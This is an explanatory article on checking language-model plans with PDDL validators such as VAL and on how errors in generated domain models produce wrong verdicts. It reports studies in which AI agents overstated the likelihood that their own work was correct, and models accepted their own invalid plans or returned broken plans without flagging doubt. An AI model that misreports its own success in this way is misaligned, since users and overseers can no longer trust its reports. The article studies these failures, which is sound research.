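# Checking language-model plans against automatically generated domain models

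## Plans, domain models and what a validator decides

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. It goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971 at SRI International. Planners in this tradition need a *domain model*, an explicit, symbolic description of the available actions, what each one requires and what each one changes. Experts have mostly written these models by hand, which is hard.

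Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a plan without a domain model. When asked how a household robot should fetch the milk, a language model returns a list of steps. The list may stop short of the goal or include a step the robot cannot carry out, and a bad step is often worded just like the others.

One remedy is to run the list through a *validator*, a program that steps through a plan in a domain model and accepts or rejects it. This requires a domain model again, and researchers have tried to produce one automatically, either by having a language model write it from text or by having an algorithm learn it from records of past actions. The result is a *generated model*. How far to trust a verdict based on a generated model depends on what a validator decides.

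### States, actions and plans

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Any fact not in the set counts as false, which planning researchers call the closed-world assumption. An action has three lists of facts. Its *preconditions* must hold before anyone can carry it out, its *add effects* become true afterwards, and its *delete effects* become false. A *goal* is a set of facts that should hold at the end, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions.

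Take a one-armed robot in a kitchen, with four actions:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-to-fridge | nothing | at-fridge | nothing |
| open-fridge | at-fridge, hand-empty | fridge-open | nothing |
| take-milk | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty | holding-milk | hand-empty |
| close-fridge | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty | nothing | fridge-open |

The robot starts away from the fridge with its hand empty, the fridge door shut and the kitchen light on, so the initial state is {hand-empty, light-on}. The goal is {holding-milk}. No action requires or changes light-on; like many facts about a kitchen, it has no bearing on the task. We stipulate that these four rows are the *true model* of the kitchen, meaning the rules by which it really behaves. Any other model of the kitchen is right or wrong by comparison with them.

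Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, write the three lists of an action a as prec(a), add(a) and del(a). The action is applicable in a state s if every precondition is in s, that is, if prec(a) ⊆ s. Applying it gives the next state:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is s with the deleted facts removed and the added facts then inserted. Facts in neither list carry over unchanged, which is why the light stays on. The order matters only if a fact appears in both lists, in which case it ends up true. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) forbid such overlaps in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*.

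Now take a plan a₁, …, aₙ, an initial state s₀ and a goal g, and let sᵢ be the state after the i-th action. The plan is valid if it meets two conditions:

1. Each action is applicable in the state before it: prec(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i from 1 to n.
2. The goal holds in the last state: g ⊆ sₙ.

A plan that meets condition 1 is *executable*, whether or not it achieves the goal. "Go-to-fridge, open-fridge" is executable but not valid, because it leaves the robot at an open fridge without the milk.

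### One action in PDDL

Most planning programs read their models in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that entrants to the first International Planning Competition could all work from the same files. In PDDL, take-milk looks like this:

```
(:action take-milk
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-fridge) (fridge-open) (hand-empty))
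  :effect (and (holding-milk) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The first line names the action. The second lists its parameters, and there are none here because the kitchen has one fridge and one carton. In a larger kitchen, a variable such as `?item` would let a single "take" action cover every object the robot can pick up. The third line gives the preconditions, and the `and` means all of them must hold. The last line gives the effects. A bare fact is an add effect, and a fact inside `not` is a delete effect.

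Actions like this one go into a domain file, which stays the same from task to task. A separate problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. For the robot, the initial state is `(:init (hand-empty) (light-on))` and the goal is `(:goal (holding-milk))`.

### Stepping through a plan

Suppose that a language model proposes "go-to-fridge, take-milk". A person giving directions might well say the same and leave the door to common sense. A validator works through it literally:

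| Step | Action | Precondition check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | {hand-empty, light-on} |
| 1 | go-to-fridge | nothing to check | {at-fridge, hand-empty, light-on} |
| 2 | take-milk | at-fridge and hand-empty hold; fridge-open does not | none |

The validator rejects the plan at step 2, and since there is no state after a failed action, it has nothing to evaluate any later steps against. It can also report why. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a way to turn a validator's output into English for a language model to act on, with a message that begins "The action at step x is not executable due to unmet precondition(s)" and then lists them. Here the message would name step 2 and fridge-open. The language model tries again with "go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk":

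| Step | Action | Precondition check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | {hand-empty, light-on} |
| 1 | go-to-fridge | nothing to check | {at-fridge, hand-empty, light-on} |
| 2 | open-fridge | at-fridge and hand-empty hold | {at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, light-on} |
| 3 | take-milk | at-fridge, fridge-open and hand-empty hold | {at-fridge, fridge-open, holding-milk, light-on} |

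The last state contains holding-milk, so the validator reports that the plan is valid. If the plan had stopped after step 2, the validator would have reported an unmet goal. The same 2023 work also uses feedback about actions with illegal parameters, such as an object of the wrong type.

This is easy bookkeeping, but people slip at it. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained language models on worked examples from Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which an arm that holds one block at a time builds towers. In one of their sample prompts the goal is to have block a on b and b on c. The model answer correctly rejects a plan that stacks blocks without first picking them up, and then offers a replacement: pick up a, stack a on b, pick up b, stack b on c. The replacement is invalid too. Stacking a on b deletes the fact that b is clear, and picking up b requires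 that fact, so a validator would stop at the third step. (Putting b on c first works.)

### VAL

The usual validator for PDDL is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL* how they first built it for the third planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. According to ICAPS's *Resources*, the download page for that competition's tools, it checks syntax and types as well as validity. It also handles actions that take time and quantities that change continuously. For example, if a battery must stay above a minimum charge throughout an activity, VAL has to calculate the charge as a function of time and check that it never falls below that minimum.

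By default, VAL reports only that a plan failed. A verbose option identifies the failed action, and a separate advice component lists the facts that would have to change for the action's precondition to hold. For the first milk plan, the advice would be to set fridge-open to true. The advice generally does not specify which action would make that change, or whether adding it would interfere with a later part of the plan.

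*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) applies VAL to a model of Beagle 2, a Mars lander lost in December 2003. The model had grown to nearly 70 actions. In one example, a human operator drafts a plan to photograph a rock and then examine it under the lander's microscope. VAL rejects the draft because the microscope is out of focus and the arm is not at the rock. Only one action in the model can bring the microscope into focus, so the software inserts it, along with an arm movement. The focusing action also has an unmet precondition, which the software deliberately leaves for the next round so that the operator can accept or change each repair.

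### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

For each action in a plan, a validator looks up a few preconditions in the current state and then updates the state. It does this once per step. Lin and colleagues note that checking a classical plan therefore takes polynomial time, meaning that the cost grows only moderately with the size of the model and the length of the plan. (This assumes that the plan only has to be a workable sequence of steps. If it must also follow from a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, the general checking problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for all cases.)

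Finding a plan means searching among possible states, and their number doubles with every fact. The kitchen has five facts and so at most 32 states, but with 50 facts there can be more than a million billion. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This is true even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The plan may also be exponentially long, in which case checking it takes a long time even if each step is quick to check.

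A validator can reject every plan it is given, but it cannot establish that no valid plan exists. Suppose the goal in the kitchen example is changed to holding the milk and having the fridge shut. Taking the milk requires an open door, closing the door requires an empty hand, and no action empties the hand again, so no plan can achieve both. Proving this takes an argument about all possible plans, or a planner that searches exhaustively.

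Checking a plan takes less computation than finding one, so it is practical to let a language model propose plans and a validator filter them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave language models tasks in PDDL and discarded every plan that the validator VAL rejected. One plan that passed, from OpenAI's GPT-5, was 1,729 steps long.

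### Proving the checker correct

Validators can have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) constructed cases in which VAL accepted plans that were wrong under the rules of PDDL. If an action needed the fact `(P OA OB)`, VAL accepted `(P O AOB)` instead, because both pairs of names spell OAOB when joined. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action with no preconditions, and go-to-fridge is such an action. Neither bug had shown up on the competition benchmarks. The first depends on an unlucky choice of names, so it is probably rare in ordinary use, but a tool meant to add confidence should be more reliable.

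Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore defined the meaning of a fragment of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs. They built a validator and proved that it reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL's source code, which makes it much easier for a person to confirm that the definition is the intended one. The validator runs at speeds comparable to VAL's. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files, or the command line. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to actions with durations, where PDDL's rules are ambiguous enough that people disagree about which plans are correct.

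A proof of this kind rules out bugs in the checker, but not errors in the domain model. If a kitchen model omits fridge-open from the preconditions of take-milk, the verified validator will accept "go-to-fridge, take-milk". The theorem still holds, because the plan is valid in that model.

### Symbolic models and neural predictors

Researchers also use the term "world model" for neural networks that take a state, often a camera image or a passage of text, and an action, and predict the next state. What the network has learned is stored in many numerical weights, so nobody can look up take-milk and read that the door must be open. Given a shut door and the action take-milk, the network still outputs a next state. The prediction may be right (a hand against a door) or wrong (a hand holding milk), but either way the output doesn't identify an unmet precondition to send back to the planner.

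A symbolic model explicitly marks impossible actions as invalid. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system for household robots with a function that returns the next state if an action's preconditions hold and a special symbol for an invalid transition if they don't. One precondition is that a container, such as a fridge, must be open before the robot can reach what is inside. Because a failed check identifies the unmet condition, GAVEL can often insert the missing step without another call to the language model. With checking and repair combined, the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, rose from 41.2% to 91.8% on 100 long tasks in a simulated household. This result does not show how much of the gain came from checking alone.

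The two kinds of world model differ in form. An algorithm can also learn a symbolic model from data, and a validator like VAL can use that model as long as it lists preconditions and effects.

### Valid in the model and valid in the world

A validator checks a plan against a domain model, not against the kitchen where the robot has to carry it out. A plan is therefore valid only relative to a model, and the verdict is informative about the kitchen only to the extent that this model matches the true one.

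This gap does not arise on benchmarks. Corrêa and colleagues gave the language models PDDL files that fully defined each task, with no physical environment that could differ from them. Stein and colleagues had a language model write programs that solve every task in a domain, along with proofs, which the proof checker Lean confirmed for 12 of 13 domains. The proofs cover an unlimited number of tasks, but they too hold only relative to the PDDL domain and stated constraints on the tasks.

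Outside benchmarks, a domain model can be wrong about the current facts or about the rules. An error about the facts occurs when, for example, a robot's record still includes fridge-open after somebody has shut the door. Wang and colleagues deal with such errors by keeping the hidden physical state separate from the state the robot believes it is in, and by updating its beliefs about where objects are as it looks around. Their formal problem statement uses the same action rules for both states, so the robot can be wrong about where the milk is but not about what taking it requires. When a domain model is generated, its rules may also be wrong.

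Mistakes in the rules can make a validator accept a plan that is infeasible in the true domain or reject one that is feasible there. Lin, Grastien and colleagues distinguish these two cases in their work on repairing flawed planning domains. A generated model is *sound* if it accepts only plans that are valid in the true domain, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. A model can have either property without the other, or neither.

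## Errors that language models leave in plans without signalling doubt

Checking every plan is worthwhile only if language models return invalid plans that look as reliable as valid ones. Whether they do depends on what counts as a sign of doubt. A language model *commits* to a plan when it returns one although it could have declined or declared the task impossible. It *endorses* a plan if it says yes when asked whether the plan works. It may also *state a high probability* of success when asked for a number. People call all three "confident", but a language model that returns a bad plan without comment might not endorse it if asked. Most experiments on planning measure only commitment.

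The clearest figures on stated probabilities come from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent, built on the same language model, read each finished code change and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were also little help in deciding which changes to trust, because those for failed attempts looked much like those for successful ones. They scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would correct the averages without improving these scores. The exact numbers are for code changes and may not carry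 over to symbolic plans.

### Four kinds of error

The kitchen robot can illustrate the errors that a validator has to deal with:

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown action or object | pour-milk, which the domain model does not contain | The syntax and type check, before the first step |
| Unmet precondition | take-milk while the fridge is shut | The precondition check at that step |
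| Goal not reached | go-to-fridge, open-fridge, and nothing more | The goal check on the last state |
| Plan for an impossible task | Any plan for holding the milk with the fridge shut | One of the checks above, but none of them reveals that the task is impossible |

One plan can contain several errors, but a validator stops at the first unmet precondition. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) also look for the first rule violation in a plan and treat whatever follows as its consequence.

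Kumar and Cohen asked DeepSeek V3 for routes between two rooms on an 8-by-8 grid, with a map and the rules in the prompt. Only 16% of the plans were executable, meaning that they stayed on the grid and out of the walls, and none reached the goal. A more structured prompt raised the executable share to 40%. Adding correct answers from 60 practice tasks, for the steps at which the language model had first gone wrong, raised it to 89%, and all of those plans reached the goal. Kumar and Cohen suspect that the language model had not been consistently using the rules in its prompt.

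### Why rejections cannot prove a task impossible

Given the impossible task of holding the milk with the fridge shut, a language model proposes "go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk, close-fridge". The validator rejects the last step because close-fridge needs an empty hand. When the language model drops that step, the validator reports an unmet goal because the fridge is still open. Both verdicts are correct, but a repairable plan could receive the same ones, so the user cannot tell whether to ask for another attempt or give up.

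More failed attempts do not show that the task is unsolvable. Under the standard definition, given in *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), a task is unsolvable if no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The kitchen allows infinitely many sequences, since the robot can open and close the fridge any number of times, so a validator that has rejected a thousand of them has still left others unchecked.

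A planner can settle it by keeping track of states instead of plans. At the start, the only applicable action is go-to-fridge. At the fridge, the robot can open the door. With the door open, it can close it again, which leads back to a state the planner has already seen, or it can take the milk. Once it holds the milk, only go-to-fridge is applicable, and that changes nothing. So the robot can reach just four states:

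1. {hand-empty, light-on}
2. {at-fridge, hand-empty, light-on}
3. {at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, light-on}
4. {at-fridge, fridge-open, holding-milk, light-on}

The only state with holding-milk also has fridge-open, so no plan exists in this model. (If the model is wrong about the kitchen, the robot may still manage it.)

In larger domains, a search for a plan may have to stop early, and then failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) searched for plans in seven domains with a fixed limit on effort. In two of the domains, the search found no plan for 37% of the tasks. They excluded these tasks from their analysis rather than labelling them impossible.

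### A test against hidden domain models

The most direct test of commitment is *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026). It gave language models 50 tasks in plain English and kept the PDDL model behind each task hidden. Three of the five domains are standard in planning research. The other two, which assign traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds, are new. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two impossible ones made by slightly changing solvable tasks, such as a delivery to a city that has lost its only truck. GPT-5 translated the PDDL into English, including what every action requires and changes, and the researchers checked the translations by hand.

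In 1,200 of the experiment's 1,800 episodes, the language model returned either a whole plan, which VAL checked, or the word UNSOLVABLE. In the other 600, it worked as an agent that could look up the current state or carry out one action at a time. An inapplicable action ended the episode, on the reasoning that in a deployed system such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

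Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the whole plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Executable plans that missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. Only 1.3% of the outputs were malformed, including those with steps that used unknown objects. The best combination was GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks.

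The agents did worse, and the best of them solved 16 of 40. This is surprising, because an agent could have obtained everything in the whole-plan prompt with four queries, then worked out a complete plan before acting. The instructions also advised checking the state when unsure, but only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a new check.

On impossible tasks, the language models recognised the problem in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Of the 22 correct answers given without acting, 13 concerned a single task, in which a robot has no gripper that can pick anything up. Only one of the 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks ended with a false claim that no plan existed. An answer of UNSOLVABLE was therefore correct 32 times out of 33, but its absence was only weak evidence that a plan existed.

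The models in this experiment were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models that were not trained for long reasoning, because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. They also ran each combination only once per task. The results are good evidence of how these models fail, but they do not give error rates for current models.

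### Stronger models and unfamiliar names

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do far better. Corrêa and colleagues first posted their comparison with classical planners in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight competition domains. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task. The researchers also ran every task with random strings in place of all the names. Renaming doesn't change the task for a classical planner, but a language model can no longer draw on what "truck" or "stack" usually means.

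| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won one track of the 2023 planning competition, so a language model that solves more tasks than it does is a real change. The totals hide large differences between domains. In an elevator domain called Miconic, for example, each classical planner solved all 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Gemini solved only slightly fewer tasks after renaming. Its written reasoning suggests that in four of the eight domains it often recognised the original from its structure, which may be one reason the loss was small. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in the other four domains combined, so recognition cannot be the whole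 explanation.

In an October 2026 experiment, Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, 40 solvable Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when all of them had been replaced, though with so few tasks the uncertainty ranges around these two figures overlap slightly. The model refused none of the tasks at any stage, even when its plans were much less likely to be valid. Refusing would have been wrong, since every task had a plan, but it would at least have warned the user.

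Cheng and Ling (2026) report the newest figures on plan validity in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. They gave seven models 320 sliding puzzles on a 4-by-4 board, three times each, and asked for the full list of moves without tools or feedback. Each puzzle's shortest solution took 10 to 40 moves.

| Model | Goal reached | Legal moves, goal missed | Illegal move |
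|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 (each) | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 808 | 135 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 802 | 142 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 576 | 338 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 538 | 389 | 33 |

On a separate set of boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, the top three models again reached the goal every time, while Luna and Haiku did so in only 10% and 12% of attempts. A validator would therefore have rejected none of the strongest models' plans in this domain, but it would have accepted many that were longer than necessary. The prompt asked for a shortest solution, and even Astra found one in only 27% of its attempts.

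The smaller models' plans mostly failed because they didn't reach the goal, whereas most failures in the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues were unmet preconditions. The rules of the puzzle probably explain the difference, since a move is legal as long as the blank space has somewhere to go, but the goal fixes the position of every tile. Checking only the preconditions would have missed most of the bad plans. Cheng and Ling's prompt offered no way to decline, and every board had a solution, so their figures measure the validity of the plans and not the models' confidence.

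Evidence on how newer models handle impossible tasks is thinner. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made everyday tool-use tasks impossible in four ways and measured how often language models refused them:

| Reason the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
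|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory constraints | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Necessary tool removed | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Image not accessible | 89% | 16% | 53% |

These rates are much higher than 8.9%, but they vary too much for a single number to describe a model's ability to recognise an impossible task. They are also only roughly comparable with that figure, because Sun and colleagues used a language model to score the answers, and their benchmark has no domain model that a program could use to check each action. A contradiction stated in the request may also be easier to notice than one that follows only from the effects of several actions, as in the kitchen.

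### Language models as judges of their own plans

One alternative to a validator is to ask the language model whether its plan works, which tests whether the model endorses the plan. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write Blocksworld plans and judge them in a separate prompt. It could revise a rejected plan up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks on its first attempt, 55 when it judged its own plans and 88 when the validator VAL judged them. VAL used the true domain model. With a generated domain model, the gain also depends on that model's quality.

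VAL also checked the 100 final plans from the self-judging runs. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false-acceptance rate of 84%, and had wrongly rejected only one of the 55 valid plans. The 84% probably overstates how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans, because a run ended as soon as it accepted a plan, whereas the invalid plans it caught went back for revision and mostly dropped out of the count.

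A follow-up gives a lower figure. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with VAL's on 500 plans in each of two domains:

| Domain | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same rules under obscure names) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

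GPT-4 rejected almost every plan when the domain used obscure names, which kept false acceptances low but made it useless as a judge for finding good plans. Stechly and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 no criticism, sending it the same Blocksworld prompt up to 25 times and using VAL to pick out any valid plan. This raised the success rate from 40% to 72%, so much of the benefit of a reliable checker comes from allowing more guesses.

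Later work found that self-criticism can help if the prompt explains how to do it. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the language model the domain definition and told it to take the plan one action at a time, check the preconditions and work out the next state. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini came close to the result obtained using a validator's verdicts. The gains were smaller on a hard logistics dataset, where success rose from 18.9% to 32.8%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

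These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well judge plans more accurately. But Bohnet and colleagues prescribe the same procedure that VAL carries out, except that a language model performs the steps. The prompt must still include a domain model, and a mistake in it could cause errors in the language model's verdicts, just as it would in VAL's.

In the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents gained nothing from a critic, a second call to the same language model that reviewed every action before the agent carried it out. Unmet preconditions ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. Rejected proposals also counted towards the agent's call limit, so 15% of these episodes ran out of calls, up from 0.6%. Agents with the critic recognised none of the impossible tasks. One likely reason is that the critic had access only to the record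 of the agent's calls and could not look up the state.

### Agents that succeed after invalid actions

Software agents can often retry after an error. For example, an agent might try to remove a contact from an address book without knowing the contact's identifier. The tool returns an error, the agent looks up the identifier, and the second attempt works. A benchmark that checks only the final state counts this as a success, although a validator would have rejected the original plan at its first call.

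Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measure what such benchmarks miss. A prefix is the first k actions of a run. A program without a language model replays each run to find how long its prefixes stay executable and where the first invalid action occurs. On 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, they compared GPT-5.4 under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Final success | Runs with no invalid action |
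|---|---|---|
| Decides step by step, without a plan | 61% | 69% |
| Follows its own unchecked plan | 94% | 47% |
| Follows a plan that a language model has checked first | 94% | 94% |

Planning ahead raised the success rate but also made invalid actions more common. A simple identity shows how both can happen. Let q be the share of runs with no invalid action, s the success rate among those runs, and r the success rate among the others. Then:

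final success = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Llama 4 Maverick with an unchecked plan is an extreme case. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no invalid action, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 runs recovered from invalid actions and succeeded, which brought the final success rate to 74%. More than nine in ten of its successes therefore came after an invalid action. That may be acceptable when an invalid action only produces an error message, but it is worse for an agent that makes payments or moves physical objects.

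Checking the plan in advance did not help everywhere. On a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, it raised the share of GPT-5.4 runs with no invalid action from 48% to 94%, but final success fell slightly, from 69% to 63%. On simulated airline and retail customer service, Rezaeian and colleagues found no consistent benefit. They suggest that the customer's replies can make a plan out of date before the agent finishes it.

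## How a mistake in the domain model becomes a wrong verdict

In the experiments above, VAL checked plans against each benchmark's own domain model. A validator that uses a generated model can make two kinds of error. In a *false acceptance*, it accepts a plan that is invalid in the true model, which could send the kitchen robot's hand into a shut fridge door. In a *false rejection*, it rejects a plan that is valid in the true model, such as one that would have fetched the milk.

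### Sound and complete models

A sound model never causes a false acceptance, and a complete model never causes a false rejection. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, define both properties one step at a time. A *transition* is a triple (s, a, s′): a state, an action that the model allows in that state, and the state that results. If T_gen is the set of all transitions in the generated model and T_true the set in the true model, then:

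- the generated model is sound if T_gen ⊆ T_true
- the generated model is complete if T_gen ⊇ T_true

A valid plan is a chain of transitions that ends in a goal state, so the same inclusions hold for the sets of valid plans. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) call a sound model "safe". They note that such a model may forbid an action in states where the true model allows it, and so have no plan for some solvable tasks.

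A model whose only mistakes are extra preconditions is still sound, because they only remove transitions. A model whose only mistakes are missing preconditions is still complete, because omitting preconditions only adds transitions. A wrong effect usually makes the model neither sound nor complete, because the model then contains a transition that never happens and lacks the one that does.

Soundness alone does not make a model useful. Aineto and Scala give the example of a model in which every action requires every fact to be both true and false. This model is sound because it allows no transitions, but it rejects every plan with at least one step. A model that is certain to be complete, on the other hand, must allow both outcomes if the evidence leaves open whether take-milk empties the hand. The validators described so far cannot use such a model directly because they compute a single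 next state.

These definitions cover every state, including those the robot never reaches. Suppose the generated model drops at-fridge from the preconditions of take-milk. The model is then unsound because it lets a robot on the far side of the kitchen take the milk whenever the fridge door is open. But from the usual starting state, the robot has to go to the fridge to open it, and no action moves the robot away again, so every verdict is still correct. If somebody leaves the fridge open before the task begins, however, the validator wrongly accepts "take-milk" alone as a complete plan.

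### Errors in the actions

Each of the following models contains one mistake and is otherwise identical to the true model of the kitchen:

| Mistake in the generated model | Task and plan | In the true model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-milk does not need fridge-open | Hold the milk: go-to-fridge, take-milk | Invalid | Accepted |
| take-milk also needs light-on | Hold the milk, starting in the dark: go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk | Valid | Rejected |
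| take-milk does not delete hand-empty | Hold the milk with the fridge shut: go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk, close-fridge | Invalid | Accepted |
| open-fridge does not add fridge-open | Hold the milk: go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk | Valid | Rejected |

The extra light-on precondition can cause a wrong verdict only when the light is off. In the original task the light is on throughout, so the validator would accept the correct plan and nobody would notice the mistake. A developer who tests the model only on tasks where the light stays on could run thousands of them without seeing a wrong verdict.

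The missing delete effect is harder to trace, because the wrong verdict appears one step after the mistake:

| Step | Action | State in the true model | State in the generated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | take-milk | {at-fridge, fridge-open, holding-milk, light-on} | {at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, holding-milk, light-on} |
| 4 | close-fridge | none, because hand-empty does not hold | {at-fridge, hand-empty, holding-milk, light-on} |

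The generated model treats the one-armed robot's hand as empty even while it holds the milk. The robot can therefore close the door, and the goal appears to hold. A classical planner using this model would find a plan, even though no plan can achieve the goal in the real kitchen.

If open-fridge has no add effect, no action in the model can open the door, so no plan can get the milk. The validator's feedback is also misleading, because it lists fridge-open as the unmet precondition of take-milk even though the plan already contains the right step for it. A language model that acts on this message may add a second open-fridge, which still leaves the precondition unmet, or replace a good plan with a worse one.

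*Simulation to Rules* (2025) describes a mistake of this kind in a generated model of FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a frozen lake without stepping into holes. The model allowed the player to move right onto a hole. A second neural network, which predicts the outcome of each move, predicted that this one would fail, and the disagreement served as a signal to revise the domain model.

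If every precondition and goal requires a fact to be *true*, extra facts in a state can never make a plan fail. The type of mistake then determines which way the verdict can be wrong. A model that omits a precondition, omits a delete effect or invents an add effect can accept invalid plans. A model that invents a precondition, omits an add effect or invents a delete effect can reject valid ones.

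Aineto and Scala's definitions also allow negative preconditions and goals, which require a fact to be false. The pattern reverses for mistakes in effects when the requirement is negative. In the earlier model, open-fridge does not add fridge-open. If the goal is for the robot to stand at the fridge with the door shut, the plan "go-to-fridge, open-fridge" fails in the true kitchen because it leaves the door open, but the validator accepts it because the door stays shut in the generated model. If close-fridge does not delete fridge-open, the validator rejects a plan that shuts the door. Mistakes in preconditions do not reverse, because omitting a requirement, positive or negative, always makes an action easier to apply.

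Two mistakes can also cancel out on a correct plan. If open-fridge does not add fridge-open and take-milk does not require it, the validator accepts the correct plan for getting the milk, but it also accepts a plan that never opens the fridge.

### Errors in the initial state, the goal and the vocabulary

A validator also needs the problem file, which a language model may have written too. If the initial state wrongly includes fridge-open, the validator accepts "go-to-fridge, take-milk", which never opens the fridge, even if the action rules are perfect. Omitting a fact usually has the opposite effect. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a delivery task in which the generated file declares the package, truck, starting point and destination but omits a connection between two locations. The file is syntactically valid, but the truck cannot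 move, so the task has no solution and a validator would reject the correct route.

A mistranslated goal can make a verdict correct for the problem file but irrelevant to the user's request. If a user asks for the milk and a shut fridge, and the problem file mentions only the milk, the validator will accept a plan that fetches the milk and leaves the fridge open.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how often incorrect problem files pass automatic checks. They had GPT-4.1-mini write each problem file from a correct domain file and an English description of the task. Their pipeline accepted the file if it passed the syntax and vocabulary checks, a planner found a plan, VAL accepted that plan, and a language-model critic judged the file faithful to the description. Rejected files went back for up to two repairs.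 On tasks from the Planetarium benchmark, with one worked example in the prompt, the pipeline accepted 58% of the files, but only 42% were equivalent to the benchmark's reference file.

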